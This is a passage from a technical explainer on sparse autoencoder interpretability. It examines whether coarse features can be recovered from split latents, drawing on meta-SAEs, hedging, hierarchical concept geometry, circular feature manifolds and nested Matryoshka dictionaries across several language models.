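If the latents of a large dictionary are sums of simpler directions, it should be possible to find those directions. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each decoder direction dᵢ as

dᵢ ≈ b + Σₘ gₘ(i) eₘ

where the eₘ are the directions of the meta-latents, b is an offset, and the strengths gₘ(i) are non-negative and mostly zero. For the colours and shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could reconstruct all nine compounds exactly, using two for each.

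A meta-SAE trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small explained 55.47% of their variance. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 directions, and used an average of four per direction. By a rough calculation, if the decoder directions and the meta-latents were all random, the four best-matching meta-latents for each direction would explain only about 5% of the variance in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. The decoder directions therefore share a lot of structure.

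Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein activates meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, though the last looks more like an association than a part of the concept.

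Einstein is also a doubtful example of composition. Blue things need not be square, but Einstein is always a famous scientist. A latent that fires only on Einstein might include the "scientist" and "famous" directions for the same reason that the "short" latent includes "starts with S". A meta-SAE finds shared directions whether the concepts are independent or one implies the other, so its results don't distinguish the two cases.

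Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions more broadly with the language model GPT-4o-mini. The model described each latent based on texts that activate it, and each meta-latent based on what its latents have in common. It then received the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents clearly carry information about a latent's meaning, but the four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough to pick the right one. A harder test would ask the model to tell a latent for Einstein from latents for other physicists.

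In the test most relevant to recovering coarse features, Leask and colleagues replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar decoder direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size, then retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. The directions of a large dictionary are therefore sparse non-negative sums of directions from a small one, as in the equation for "blue square", to about the same accuracy as before the substitution. The test used no text, so it doesn't show whether the Einstein latent fires when the small dictionary's latents for scientists and famous people do.

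Meta-latents may also resemble a small SAE's latents for a simpler reason. If splitting continues far enough, each decoder direction points along a small cluster of activation vectors, as in Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray of data. Training a meta-SAE on those directions is then much like training a small SAE on the activation vectors, so the two should find similar latents whether or not the model builds its representations from the parts those latents represent.

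### The unexplained 45%

The squared cosine between a decoder direction and its reconstruction by the meta-SAE is about the share of variance explained, so the average cosine is roughly 0.74. Several things could account for the unexplained variance.

The meta-SAE may leave part of a direction unexplained because it uses only four meta-latents per direction on average. If a direction were the sum of seven equal, orthogonal parts, all shared with other directions, four of them would explain 57% of it, which is close to the measured value. The meta-SAE may also miss rare parts, because it has only 2,304 meta-latents and gains little from representing a part that few decoder directions use.

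Training noise probably contributes too. Two latents from dictionaries of equal size can count as a match with a cosine just above 0.7, even though about half of the squared length of their decoder directions is not shared. Part of a decoder direction may therefore be specific to one training run.

The remainder could also be specific to that latent, such as a direction the model uses only for Einstein. Suppose each decoder direction consisted of four shared parts of equal length and one private part, all orthogonal. For the shared parts to explain 55.47%, the private part would have to be 1.8 times as long as each of them. Calling the latent a mere combination of shared parts would then be misleading.

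Some of the shared structure in a large dictionary also comes from how the SAE was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares meta-SAEs for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same model. Each meta-SAE has a quarter as many latents as its SAE and uses four on average. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explain 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions but only 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The percentage rises with dictionary size for BatchTopK SAEs and stays roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs.

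### Real features or by-products of sparsity

Researchers disagree about what split latents are. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model's true features lie in tight clusters and that the most finely split latents are closest to them. Others think the true features are the simple ones, and that the fine latents combine them because the sparsity penalty favours such combinations.

Both views predict that split latents will have similar directions, and both can explain the meta-SAE's success. If the three fruits with α = 1 were the model's true features, a meta-SAE with one meta-latent for the family would learn their average direction, which has a squared cosine of 0.67 with each fruit. The result would look like a "fruit" component plus an unexplained remainder, even though the fruits were not built from parts.

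The best argument for true fine features is that a separate direction for "the" in physics would allow sharper predictions. Suppose "the" raises the score of every noun by a, and a physics context raises the score of every physics word by b. In physics text, these effects favor "Lagrangian" over "table" after "the" by b, and "quantize" over "run" after "to" by the same amount. If the first difference should be larger, no choice of a and b will fit both. A separate direction for "the" in physics could raise the score of "Lagrangian" without also raising that of "quantize".

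The argument applies best to the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It has only one layer, so features affect the next token almost directly and their effects mostly add. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the layer's neurons, which they consider well suited to detecting conjunctions of tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the layers after layer 8 could still compute the conjunction from separate directions for "the" and for physics, so storing it is less necessary. Both groups might be right about the activations they studied.

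Evidence from retraining is also ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its random seeds, then matched each latent in the first model's dictionary with the closest one in the second's. The median correlation between activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the latents are not random. But both models learned from the same data, where the same concepts occur together, so the sparsity penalty could produce the same compounds in both. EleutherAI, a research organisation, interprets the meta-SAE results differently, as a sign that the features SAEs learn can be somewhat arbitrary.

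The model's own activations could provide a better test. If the model only adds colours and shapes, then

x(blue square) − x(blue circle) − x(red square) + x(red circle) = 0

because every colour and every shape cancels. If the model also has a separate direction for blue squares, that direction is left over. Averaging over many texts would reduce the noise, and the same comparison works for "the" and another word inside and outside physics. The answer could be a matter of degree, with a remainder that is large for some pairs and near zero for others.

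The coarse activation can be recovered whether or not each compound also has a private direction orthogonal to everything else, because projecting the compound's contribution onto "blue" still gives 1. The private directions only reduce how closely a weighted sum of the compounds can match the "blue" direction. With private components of length 1, the best cosine from the three blue compounds falls from 0.866 to 0.775.

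### Counting bits instead of active latents

If sparsity favours compounds even when they add nothing, researchers need another way to decide when a compound is worth having. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. One imagines sending the latents' activations to someone who has the decoder, and counts the bits. If L latents are active out of D, and each activation takes B bits, the message needs at most about

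L (B + log₂ D)

Naming an active latent takes log₂ D bits, which grows with the dictionary. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. The formula then gives about 2,000 bits, so the sparsest dictionary doesn't have the shortest description. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which results from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.)

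They apply the criterion to two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The three latents always give fewer active latents on average. But a latent that fires with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input, and the total can go either way. If each concept is present on 10% of inputs, the two simple latents cost 0.938 bits. If the concepts are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the three latents cost 0.954. If they coincide on 3%, the three cost 0.926. The break-even point is about 2.5%, so a fairly weak correlation is enough to justify a compound. Many concepts in ordinary text probably exceed it.

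Compounds do better on this criterion even in the example with colours and shapes. The six simple latents take 6 × H(1/3), or 5.51 bits, while the nine compounds take 9 × H(1/9), or 4.53 bits. The compounds need fewer bits because a colour always appears with some shape, even though the choice of colour is independent of the choice of shape. If a colour and a shape each appeared on only 10% of inputs, independently, the six simple latents would take 1.265 bits, and adding the nine compounds would raise this to 1.279. These totals leave out the bits needed to send the decoder, which is sent only once and matters little with enough data.

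Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different sizes and sparsities. The sparsest SAE's latents resembled whole digits from the data set, while the densest SAE's latents represented small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that many digits share. This result is encouraging, but handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

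### Training against composition

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses a meta-SAE to discourage composition during training. The main SAE and the meta-SAE take turns: the main SAE trains for ten steps, then the meta-SAE trains for five on the current decoder directions. The main SAE's loss has an extra penalty, the average over its latents of

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is near 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily, so training pushes decoder directions away from sums of a few shared parts.

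Levinson measured the φ coefficient, the correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does, on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The best setting lowered the average size of φ by 7.5% compared with an ordinary SAE, but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. A language model also scored how well a description of each latent predicted its activations. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of the matched latents improved. With the strongest penalty, φ rose by between 2.6% and 3.8%. Description scores improved by a similar amount for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, but its training had not fully converged.

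Levinson's examples show latents becoming narrower. The ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Large has one latent for "too", while the jointly trained one has a latent for "too hot" and another for "me too". In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" separates into one for food and two for web browsers. The ordinary SAE may have merged unrelated meanings in these cases. But a latent for "cookies in a text about food" could also combine a word with a context, and ordinary splitting also replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Levinson notes that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

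Another measure of composition, from *C²R* (2026), is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over the dictionary. The paper proposes a training method to reduce splitting and absorption, and this method gives the lowest average among those compared on the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

Applied to the colours and shapes, these measures disagree about which dictionary is better. Lower is better in every row.

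| Measure | Six simple latents | Nine compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total activation per input | 2 | 1.41 |
| Bits per input | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Average size of φ | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Average highest cosine with another latent | 0 | 0.5 |

The simple latents score better only on the cosine measure. The table doesn't contradict Levinson's result, because his improvement came from latents that fire together more often than chance, while the φ values in this example come entirely from latents that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue". It does mean, though, that a lower average φ is weak evidence of less composition. But the cosine measure also gives 0.5 for the three fruits with α = 1, so a high value cannot distinguish compounds of independent concepts from different kinds of one concept.

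## When the direction itself changes

Projecting onto "fruit" gave the same value for apples, bananas and pears because each child's offset was at right angles to the parent direction. If the apple offset pointed partly along "fruit" and the pear offset partly against it, apples and pears of equal strength would have different projections. So recovering the coarse feature by projection depends on whether the offsets in real models are at right angles to the parent direction. It also depends on whether the coarse direction stays the same as the dictionary grows, and on whether the concept has a single direction.

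### Parents and offsets in real models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive the right angle from a definition of what a concept's vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely. It should not favour mammals over birds, because a vector that did so would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

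It follows that every animal word must have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would raise the probability of "dog" more. Park and colleagues set the length of each concept's vector by this shared value and prove that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

where ℓ is a concept's vector. This is the condition from the fruit example, with "animal" as the parent and "mammal" as the child.

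They tested the theory on the language model Gemma-2B using 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words, then projected the held-out words and random words onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average and the random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

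*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. A calculation supports the objection. Suppose N words are assigned random vectors of length 1, which are almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. The parent is the average of all N vectors, and the child is the average of n of them. The inner product of child and parent equals the parent's squared length, 1/N, so the offset from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent even though the words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but their child's words are also a subset of the parent's.

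The scores of held-out words are better evidence, because random vectors would not produce them. They also bear more directly on recovery, because the projection claim requires all the children to have the same projection onto the parent, and the held-out words had roughly the same projection.

The theorem applies only to the final layer, after a linear transformation called whitening that gives the word vectors equal variance in every direction. Researchers usually compare SAE latents without whitening, and vectors that are orthogonal in one set of coordinates may not be in another. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) turns the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into vectors with a cosine of 0.8. A vector that is a weighted sum of others remains one after any invertible linear transformation, and the transformation does not change the activations, so the direction and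 sum claims still hold. The projection claim may not hold, because it depends on cosines.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) covers the earlier layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models. It represents each concept by the average of its members' activation vectors and takes the hierarchy from WordNet. The table compares its average cosines with those for the fruit example with α = 1 and for random word vectors. The last column assumes that every family has 4.3 children, the number at which random vectors would reproduce the measured sibling cosine.

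| Pair of vectors | Measured | Fruit example, α = 1 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Parent and child's offset | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offsets of two siblings | about −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The pattern held at every layer. The parent–child cosine is the most informative of the three measurements because it is well above the value for random vectors. The other two may follow partly from the averaging. If a parent is the average of its children, their offsets from it must sum to zero, whatever the geometry. The parent's inner products with those offsets must then also sum to zero, and the siblings' offsets point away from each other. An average near zero could also come from one child with a positive value and another with a negative one, in which case the projection claim would be false for both.

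Taken at face value, the numbers favor recovery. A parent–child cosine of 0.72 corresponds to α = 0.96, close to the value used in the fruit example. The negative cosines between siblings help the direction claim, because the offsets partly cancel in a weighted sum. With three children, the best weighted sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the parent, compared with 0.87 if the offsets were orthogonal. With four children, the cosine rises to 0.99.

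Shang and colleagues also compared the difference between two concepts, such as "dog" minus "cat", across separately trained models. After they whitened each model's activations and rotated one model's space to fit the other's, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between language models and near zero between randomly initialised models. The differences are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

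### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Park and colleagues start from what a concept vector should do, but this geometry could also arise without any such function. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. They assume that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and they find that a normalised measure of co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. For a small tree of organisms, they use the curve

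f(distance) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · distance)

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, learns vectors whose inner products approximate this measure. The inner product of two words' vectors therefore depends mostly on how far apart the words are in the tree.

Suppose "bird" and "fish" are both directly below "animal". Each is one step away from it, so

(bird − fish) · animal = f(1) − f(1) = 0

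Symmetry alone makes the contrast between siblings perpendicular to the parent. Nava and Wyart prove more broadly that, for regular trees, the main directions of variation among the word vectors first separate large branches, such as plants and animals, and then progressively smaller ones, such as birds and fish. They confirm this order in word2vec, which has no layers that could compute a hierarchy, and find the same pattern in the word vectors of Gemma 2B.

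Unlike the contrast between siblings, the offset from the parent has an inner product of f(1) − f(0), or −1.40, with the vector for the *word* "animal", and a cosine of −0.60. If the parent is instead the average of "bird" and "fish", the offset is orthogonal to it, because the two words have vectors of equal length. Orthogonality can therefore depend on how one defines the parent, and a researcher who uses a general word's vector as the parent direction may not find a right angle.

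The algebra for recovering a direction is the same whatever caused the geometry, but the cause affects how the direction should be interpreted. If co-occurrence alone can produce a clean "animal" direction, the existence of that direction is not evidence that the model uses it. Getting such evidence requires intervening on the model.

### Linear maps from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) carried out such interventions in the intermediate layers. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated how the model computes its representation of "Japan" from the activation x at "Osaka", using a linear map, Wx plus a constant. They fit a separate map for each level of a hierarchy in each of five domains, such as locations and organisms. Running a map backwards from a parent gives a direction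 in the space of its children. To predict the parent of a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activation.

They trained the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They also subtracted the true parent's direction, added another parent's, and counted how often the other parent became the more probable answer. One of their baselines used the average of a parent's children as the parent's direction. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

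| Domain | Correct parent, children's average | Correct parent, linear map | Successful interventions, children's average | Successful interventions, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

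The children's average builds the parent as an equally weighted sum of its children, which is the simplest form of the direction claim. It did worse than the linear map in every domain, especially at changing the model's answer. This counts against that form of the claim for a concept's own direction, but does not rule out a sum with unequal weights. The average may also do badly because it includes whatever all the children in the domain share, which cannot help distinguish one parent from another.

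The models' activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, but the maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to between 150 and 250. These subspaces differed between domains, though the hierarchies within them had a similar structure. One map serves every parent feature at its level, and there can be hundreds of those, so a single parent does not need 200 dimensions.

### Hedging moves the coarse direction

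Even if the model has a clean direction for a general concept, a small dictionary may not learn it. In the earlier example of hedging, the parent's only latent included some of the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues show that correlation between features is enough to cause this, even without a hierarchy.

The amount of mixing is easy to estimate for a latent that works as a switch. Let e₁ and e₂ be the orthogonal directions of two features that have strength 1 whenever they are present. Let q₁ be the probability of the second feature when the first is present, and q₀ its probability when the first is absent. Suppose the dictionary has one latent, which fires at a fixed strength exactly when the first feature is present. When the latent is off, the reconstruction is the decoder's offset b, and the squared error is smallest if b is the average of those inputs, q₀e₂. When the latent is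 on, the best reconstruction is the average of the other inputs, e₁ + q₁e₂. The latent has to supply the difference:

e₁ + (q₁ − q₀)e₂

The latent leaves out the second feature only if the two features are independent. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs in four situations, and the formula gives the right sign in all four.

| q₁ | q₀ | Predicted direction | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
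| 0.2 | 0.2 | e₁ | e₁ alone |
| 0.2 | 0 | e₁ + 0.2e₂ | e₁ with about a quarter as much e₂ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | e₁ + 0.1e₂ | e₁ with some e₂, if the sparsity penalty is low |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | e₁ − 0.1e₂ | e₁ with a negative amount of e₂ |

In the third case, making the penalty a hundred times as strong removed the mixing. A latent that includes some of e₂ also fires when only the second feature is present, and the stronger penalty increases the loss from these extra activations. The negative mixing in the last row causes no extra activations, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases, so the mixing came from the shortage of latents.

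Hedging decreases as a dictionary grows, whereas absorption increases. Hedging also changes the general latent's decoder direction, which absorption does not. Chanin and colleagues used this difference to look for hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, then trained two copies on another 250 million, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, their decoder directions in the enlarged copy should have shifted along the directions of the new latents, relative to the same latents in the other copy.

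They moved more than the projection onto 64 random directions would explain. The effect shrank as the dictionary grew. It was much larger in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. The layer and the number of active latents mattered much less than dictionary size. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages positive mixing, as in the third row of the table.

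The comparison with random directions may exaggerate the effect, particularly the small remainder at 65,536, because real decoder directions are not spread evenly through the space. The trend with dictionary size is harder to explain this way.

In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent appears to fire on references to CSS files (style sheets for web pages) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fires on the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use mainly to link CSS files. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently also contained part of the CSS feature.

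### Why the coarse latent may be the wrong target

A small example shows how far a direction can move. Suppose a general feature g is present on every input in a family, alone on half of them, with a specific feature s₁ on 30%, and with another specific feature s₂ on 20%. The three features have orthogonal directions, and each has strength 1 when present. Suppose also that each latent added to the dictionary takes over one specific feature completely, with no sparsity penalty or decoder offset.

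| Latents | Direction of the general latent | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 0.925g + 0.327s₁ + 0.195s₂ | 0.925 |
| General and s₁ | 0.973g + 0.230s₂ | 0.973 |
| General, s₁ and s₂ | g | 1 |

The latent turns by 22 degrees in total. With a matching threshold of cosine 0.7, it would count as the same latent throughout, so hedging is compatible with the many persistent latents Peng and colleagues found.

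If the first general latent is the coarse latent and the three latents in the last row are its split latents, all three claims are true. The coarse direction is a weighted sum of the split directions, and the projection gives the coarse activation exactly. But that activation is 0.925 when g is alone, 1.252 when g occurs with s₁ and 1.120 when it occurs with s₂, even though g is equally strong in all three cases. A perfect score here means only that the large dictionary can reproduce the small dictionary's mixture. The large dictionary's general latent measures g correctly but would look like an imperfect match for the coarse latent.

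Negative mixing causes the opposite problem. If two features seldom occur together, such as legal language and slang, the direction of a coarse latent for legal language may include a negative slang component. Reproducing that direction from clean latents then requires subtracting the slang latent. With only non-negative weights, the reconstruction would fail even if the large dictionary represents both features perfectly.

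The mixed direction is arguably the best summary a single latent can give, because e₁ + 0.2e₂ reconstructs typical inputs better than e₁ does. A researcher who wants to know what usually accompanies a concept may also prefer it. The mixture is a problem when someone uses the latent to measure the general concept or to steer the model. In the example, adding the coarse direction would add some of s₁ to every text, including texts unrelated to s₁.

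Comparing the coarse latent with an independent estimate of the concept's direction helps only if the estimate doesn't contain the same mixture. Averaging the fruits gave the coarse latent's direction, and averaging gives the mixture here too. The average activation vector of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it is e₁ + (q₁ − q₀)e₂. A trained classifier can do better because e₁ alone separates the two groups, so the classifier doesn't need to give e₂ any weight. Test inputs that break the correlation can also do better, such as HTML in which "rel" links something other than a style sheet.

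### Features that lie on a circle

So far every concept has had one direction, which a dictionary might estimate well or badly, but some features need more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows activations for the months arranged in a ring, in calendar order, in the language model Mistral-7B. Days of the week also form a ring. Moving an activation around its ring changes which month or day the model predicts, so the model uses the arrangement.

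Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a large dictionary has one latent for each. The twelve directions add up to zero because each month cancels the one opposite, so an equally weighted sum has no direction. Unequal weights can give a direction in the plane, but it favours some months over others. For example, if January is at angle 0, projecting the months onto its direction gives 1 for January, 0 for April and −1 for July.

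The sum claim is still true of the activations for the concept "month". Each month activates its own latent at strength 1, so the twelve activations add up to 1 for every month. Adding or projecting the latents' directions does not recover the concept.

A small dictionary might have four latents for the circle, a quarter turn apart. The one at January's angle would fire at 1 on January, 0.87 on December and February, and 0.5 on November and March. This latent roughly represents winter, and its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of the latents for those five months, with weights equal to the cosines. So the coarse latents can be recovered from the month latents, but none of them represents months in general.

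A coarse "month" direction can still exist outside the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi subtracted the average of the months within each sentence before plotting the ring, and that average may contain a component that all months share. If the months share a component c at right angles to the plane, they are children of c whose offsets sum to zero, and their equally weighted sum points exactly along c.

### How many latents a curved feature takes

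A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle or sphere. A circle has no natural set of separate parts, so a dictionary can keep dividing it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. Some higher-dimensional spheres accommodated thousands of latents.

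These extra latents use up space that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+γ), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−κ. At the best division, one more latent must be worth equally much for every feature, which means that the i-th feature receives a number of latents proportional to

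i^−(1+γ)/(1+κ)

If κ is larger than γ, the number of features that receive any latents grows in proportion to N. If κ is smaller than γ, it grows only as N^((1+κ)/(1+γ)), because the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large has latents for only 6.3 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and its loss fell slowly, a dictionary of 100 million latents had latents for only 3 million features.

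It is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured γ or κ. Michaud and colleagues also give a reason for optimism, since their SAEs stopped dividing the shape when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, and adding latents soon stopped helping. This is probably because a latent picks out a short arc with a threshold, and the threshold suits only one distance. For example, a latent that fires when its projection exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at distance 1 and 63 degrees at distance 2, but never fires at distance 0.5.

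Dalili and Mahdavi derive a lower bound on the number of latents. Suppose a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace at distance t from the origin, and the SAE may use at most k latents for it at a time. If k is smaller than d, reconstructing every point to within an error of ε requires at least

C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough and the error can be zero.

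For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of latents. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius requires 32 evenly spaced latents, and keeping it within 1% requires 315. For a six-dimensional feature with two active latents, the exponent is 2, so reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many latents. The bound allows directions to have negative coefficients, but SAE activations can't be negative, so even with two active latents a circle needs three latents instead of two.

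Allowing more active latents removes the geometric need to split a feature, but splitting still lowers the L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a suitable direction to a complete basis lowers the L1 loss even though the basis already spans the feature, for the same reason that compound latents incur a smaller L1 penalty than simple ones. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

The latents for different kinds of base64 responded to distinct patterns that researchers could name. Latents that tile a circle may have no such boundaries between them, and another training run could place them at different angles. The latents that a coarse latent splits into may then be arbitrary pieces of one continuous feature. In that case, matching individual latents between two dictionaries would fail even if both represent the feature equally well.

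### Projecting onto a subspace

For a feature with several dimensions, the natural replacement for the coarse direction is a subspace. Let V be a matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors that span the feature's subspace. The projection claim then becomes a claim about several numbers at once:

z(x) = Vᵀ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here z(x) contains the coordinates of the split latents' summed contribution within the subspace. For the months, it is a two-dimensional vector whose length measures how strongly a month is present and whose angle identifies the month.

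| Month | Projection onto January's direction | Length of z | Angle of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| March | 0.5 | 1 | 60° |
| April | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| July | −1 | 1 | 180° |

April and a text that mentions no month are indistinguishable on the line but distinct in the plane. The result also doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the circle. A dictionary with twelve latents and one with thirty would give nearly the same z if both reconstruct the feature well, even if none of their latents match.

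The length of z is not a weighted sum of the activations, because it requires squaring and taking a square root. The subspace also cannot separate two values of the same feature that occur together. If an activation vector contains both January and July at equal strength, they cancel and z is zero, just as if no month were present.

Dalili and Mahdavi build the subspace into the autoencoder. Their method, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of several directions and limits how many groups, rather than latents, can be active. In Mistral-7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE met their criterion for responding to the names of months, compared with eight SASA groups. The twelve ordinary latents that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for 28% of the 77 latents' total activation, while the top two groups accounted for 67% of the eight groups' total. One group contained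 the whole ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, SASA showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same budget, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

The same projection suits families such as the fruits, for which Zhang and colleagues concluded that the causal effect belongs to the family's subspace, not to one parent direction. Projecting onto the span of the children preserves both the kind of fruit and its strength. A further projection onto v then gives the parent's strength, whereas projecting onto v alone loses the kind of fruit.

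As with sums of random latents, accidental matches become more likely as the subspace gains dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 0.05% of a vector's squared length. A random subspace of 200 dimensions, about the size Sakata and colleagues found for a level of a hierarchy, contains 4.9%. A comparison of subspaces from two dictionaries therefore needs random subspaces of the same dimension as a control.

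## Dictionaries trained to hold broad and narrow features together

The comparisons so far are attempts to recover a broad feature after a larger dictionary has split it. Researchers have also changed the training so that one large dictionary keeps both the broad latent and the narrow ones. Each narrow latent then no longer needs to contain the broad direction, so summing the narrow latents gives a different result.

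### Narrow latents as corrections

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write the relation as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi | dog", where the last term is the vector that distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. They take this equation from Park and colleagues' work on the geometry of concepts.

For example, suppose an apple has the activation vector (1, 1) and a pear has (1, −1), with "fruit" along the first axis. A dictionary that splits "fruit" has one latent for each vector, and the two vectors add up to (2, 0), twice the fruit direction. A dictionary that refines "fruit" has a broad latent at (1, 0) and corrections at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The corrections add up to (0, 0), and no weighted sum of them gives the fruit direction, because neither has any component along it. For the same reason, projecting their contributions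 onto "fruit" gives zero on every input.

The direction and projection claims are therefore false for the corrections alone. The sum claim is true as long as every fruit is an apple or a pear, since one correction then fires at 1 whenever the fruit latent does. It is false for a text that mentions fruit without naming a kind. If the sum includes the broad latent, all three claims are trivially true, because that latent can have a weight of 1 and the corrections a weight of 0.

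The corrections also cancel in larger families. If a broad latent has to reconstruct a family on its own and fires equally strongly on every member, its best contribution is the average of the members' vectors. The corrections are then differences from that average, so they sum to zero when weighted by frequency. For the three fruits with α = 1, the average is v + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3, which has a cosine of 0.866 with v. A one-latent dictionary learned this same direction, so a broad latent that has to reconstruct the family alone is no closer to the concept's own direction than an ordinary coarse latent.

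Ordinary training favours splitting over refinement, because representing an apple with a single apple latent takes less total activation than using a fruit latent plus a correction. Learning a dictionary that refines therefore requires a different loss or architecture.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss. Its latents have a fixed order, and the designer chooses a set M of prefix sizes, the largest being the full dictionary. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without the later latents:

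L = Σ_{m in M} ‖x − b − Σ_{i ≤ m} fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + αL_aux

The term L_aux is an auxiliary loss that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

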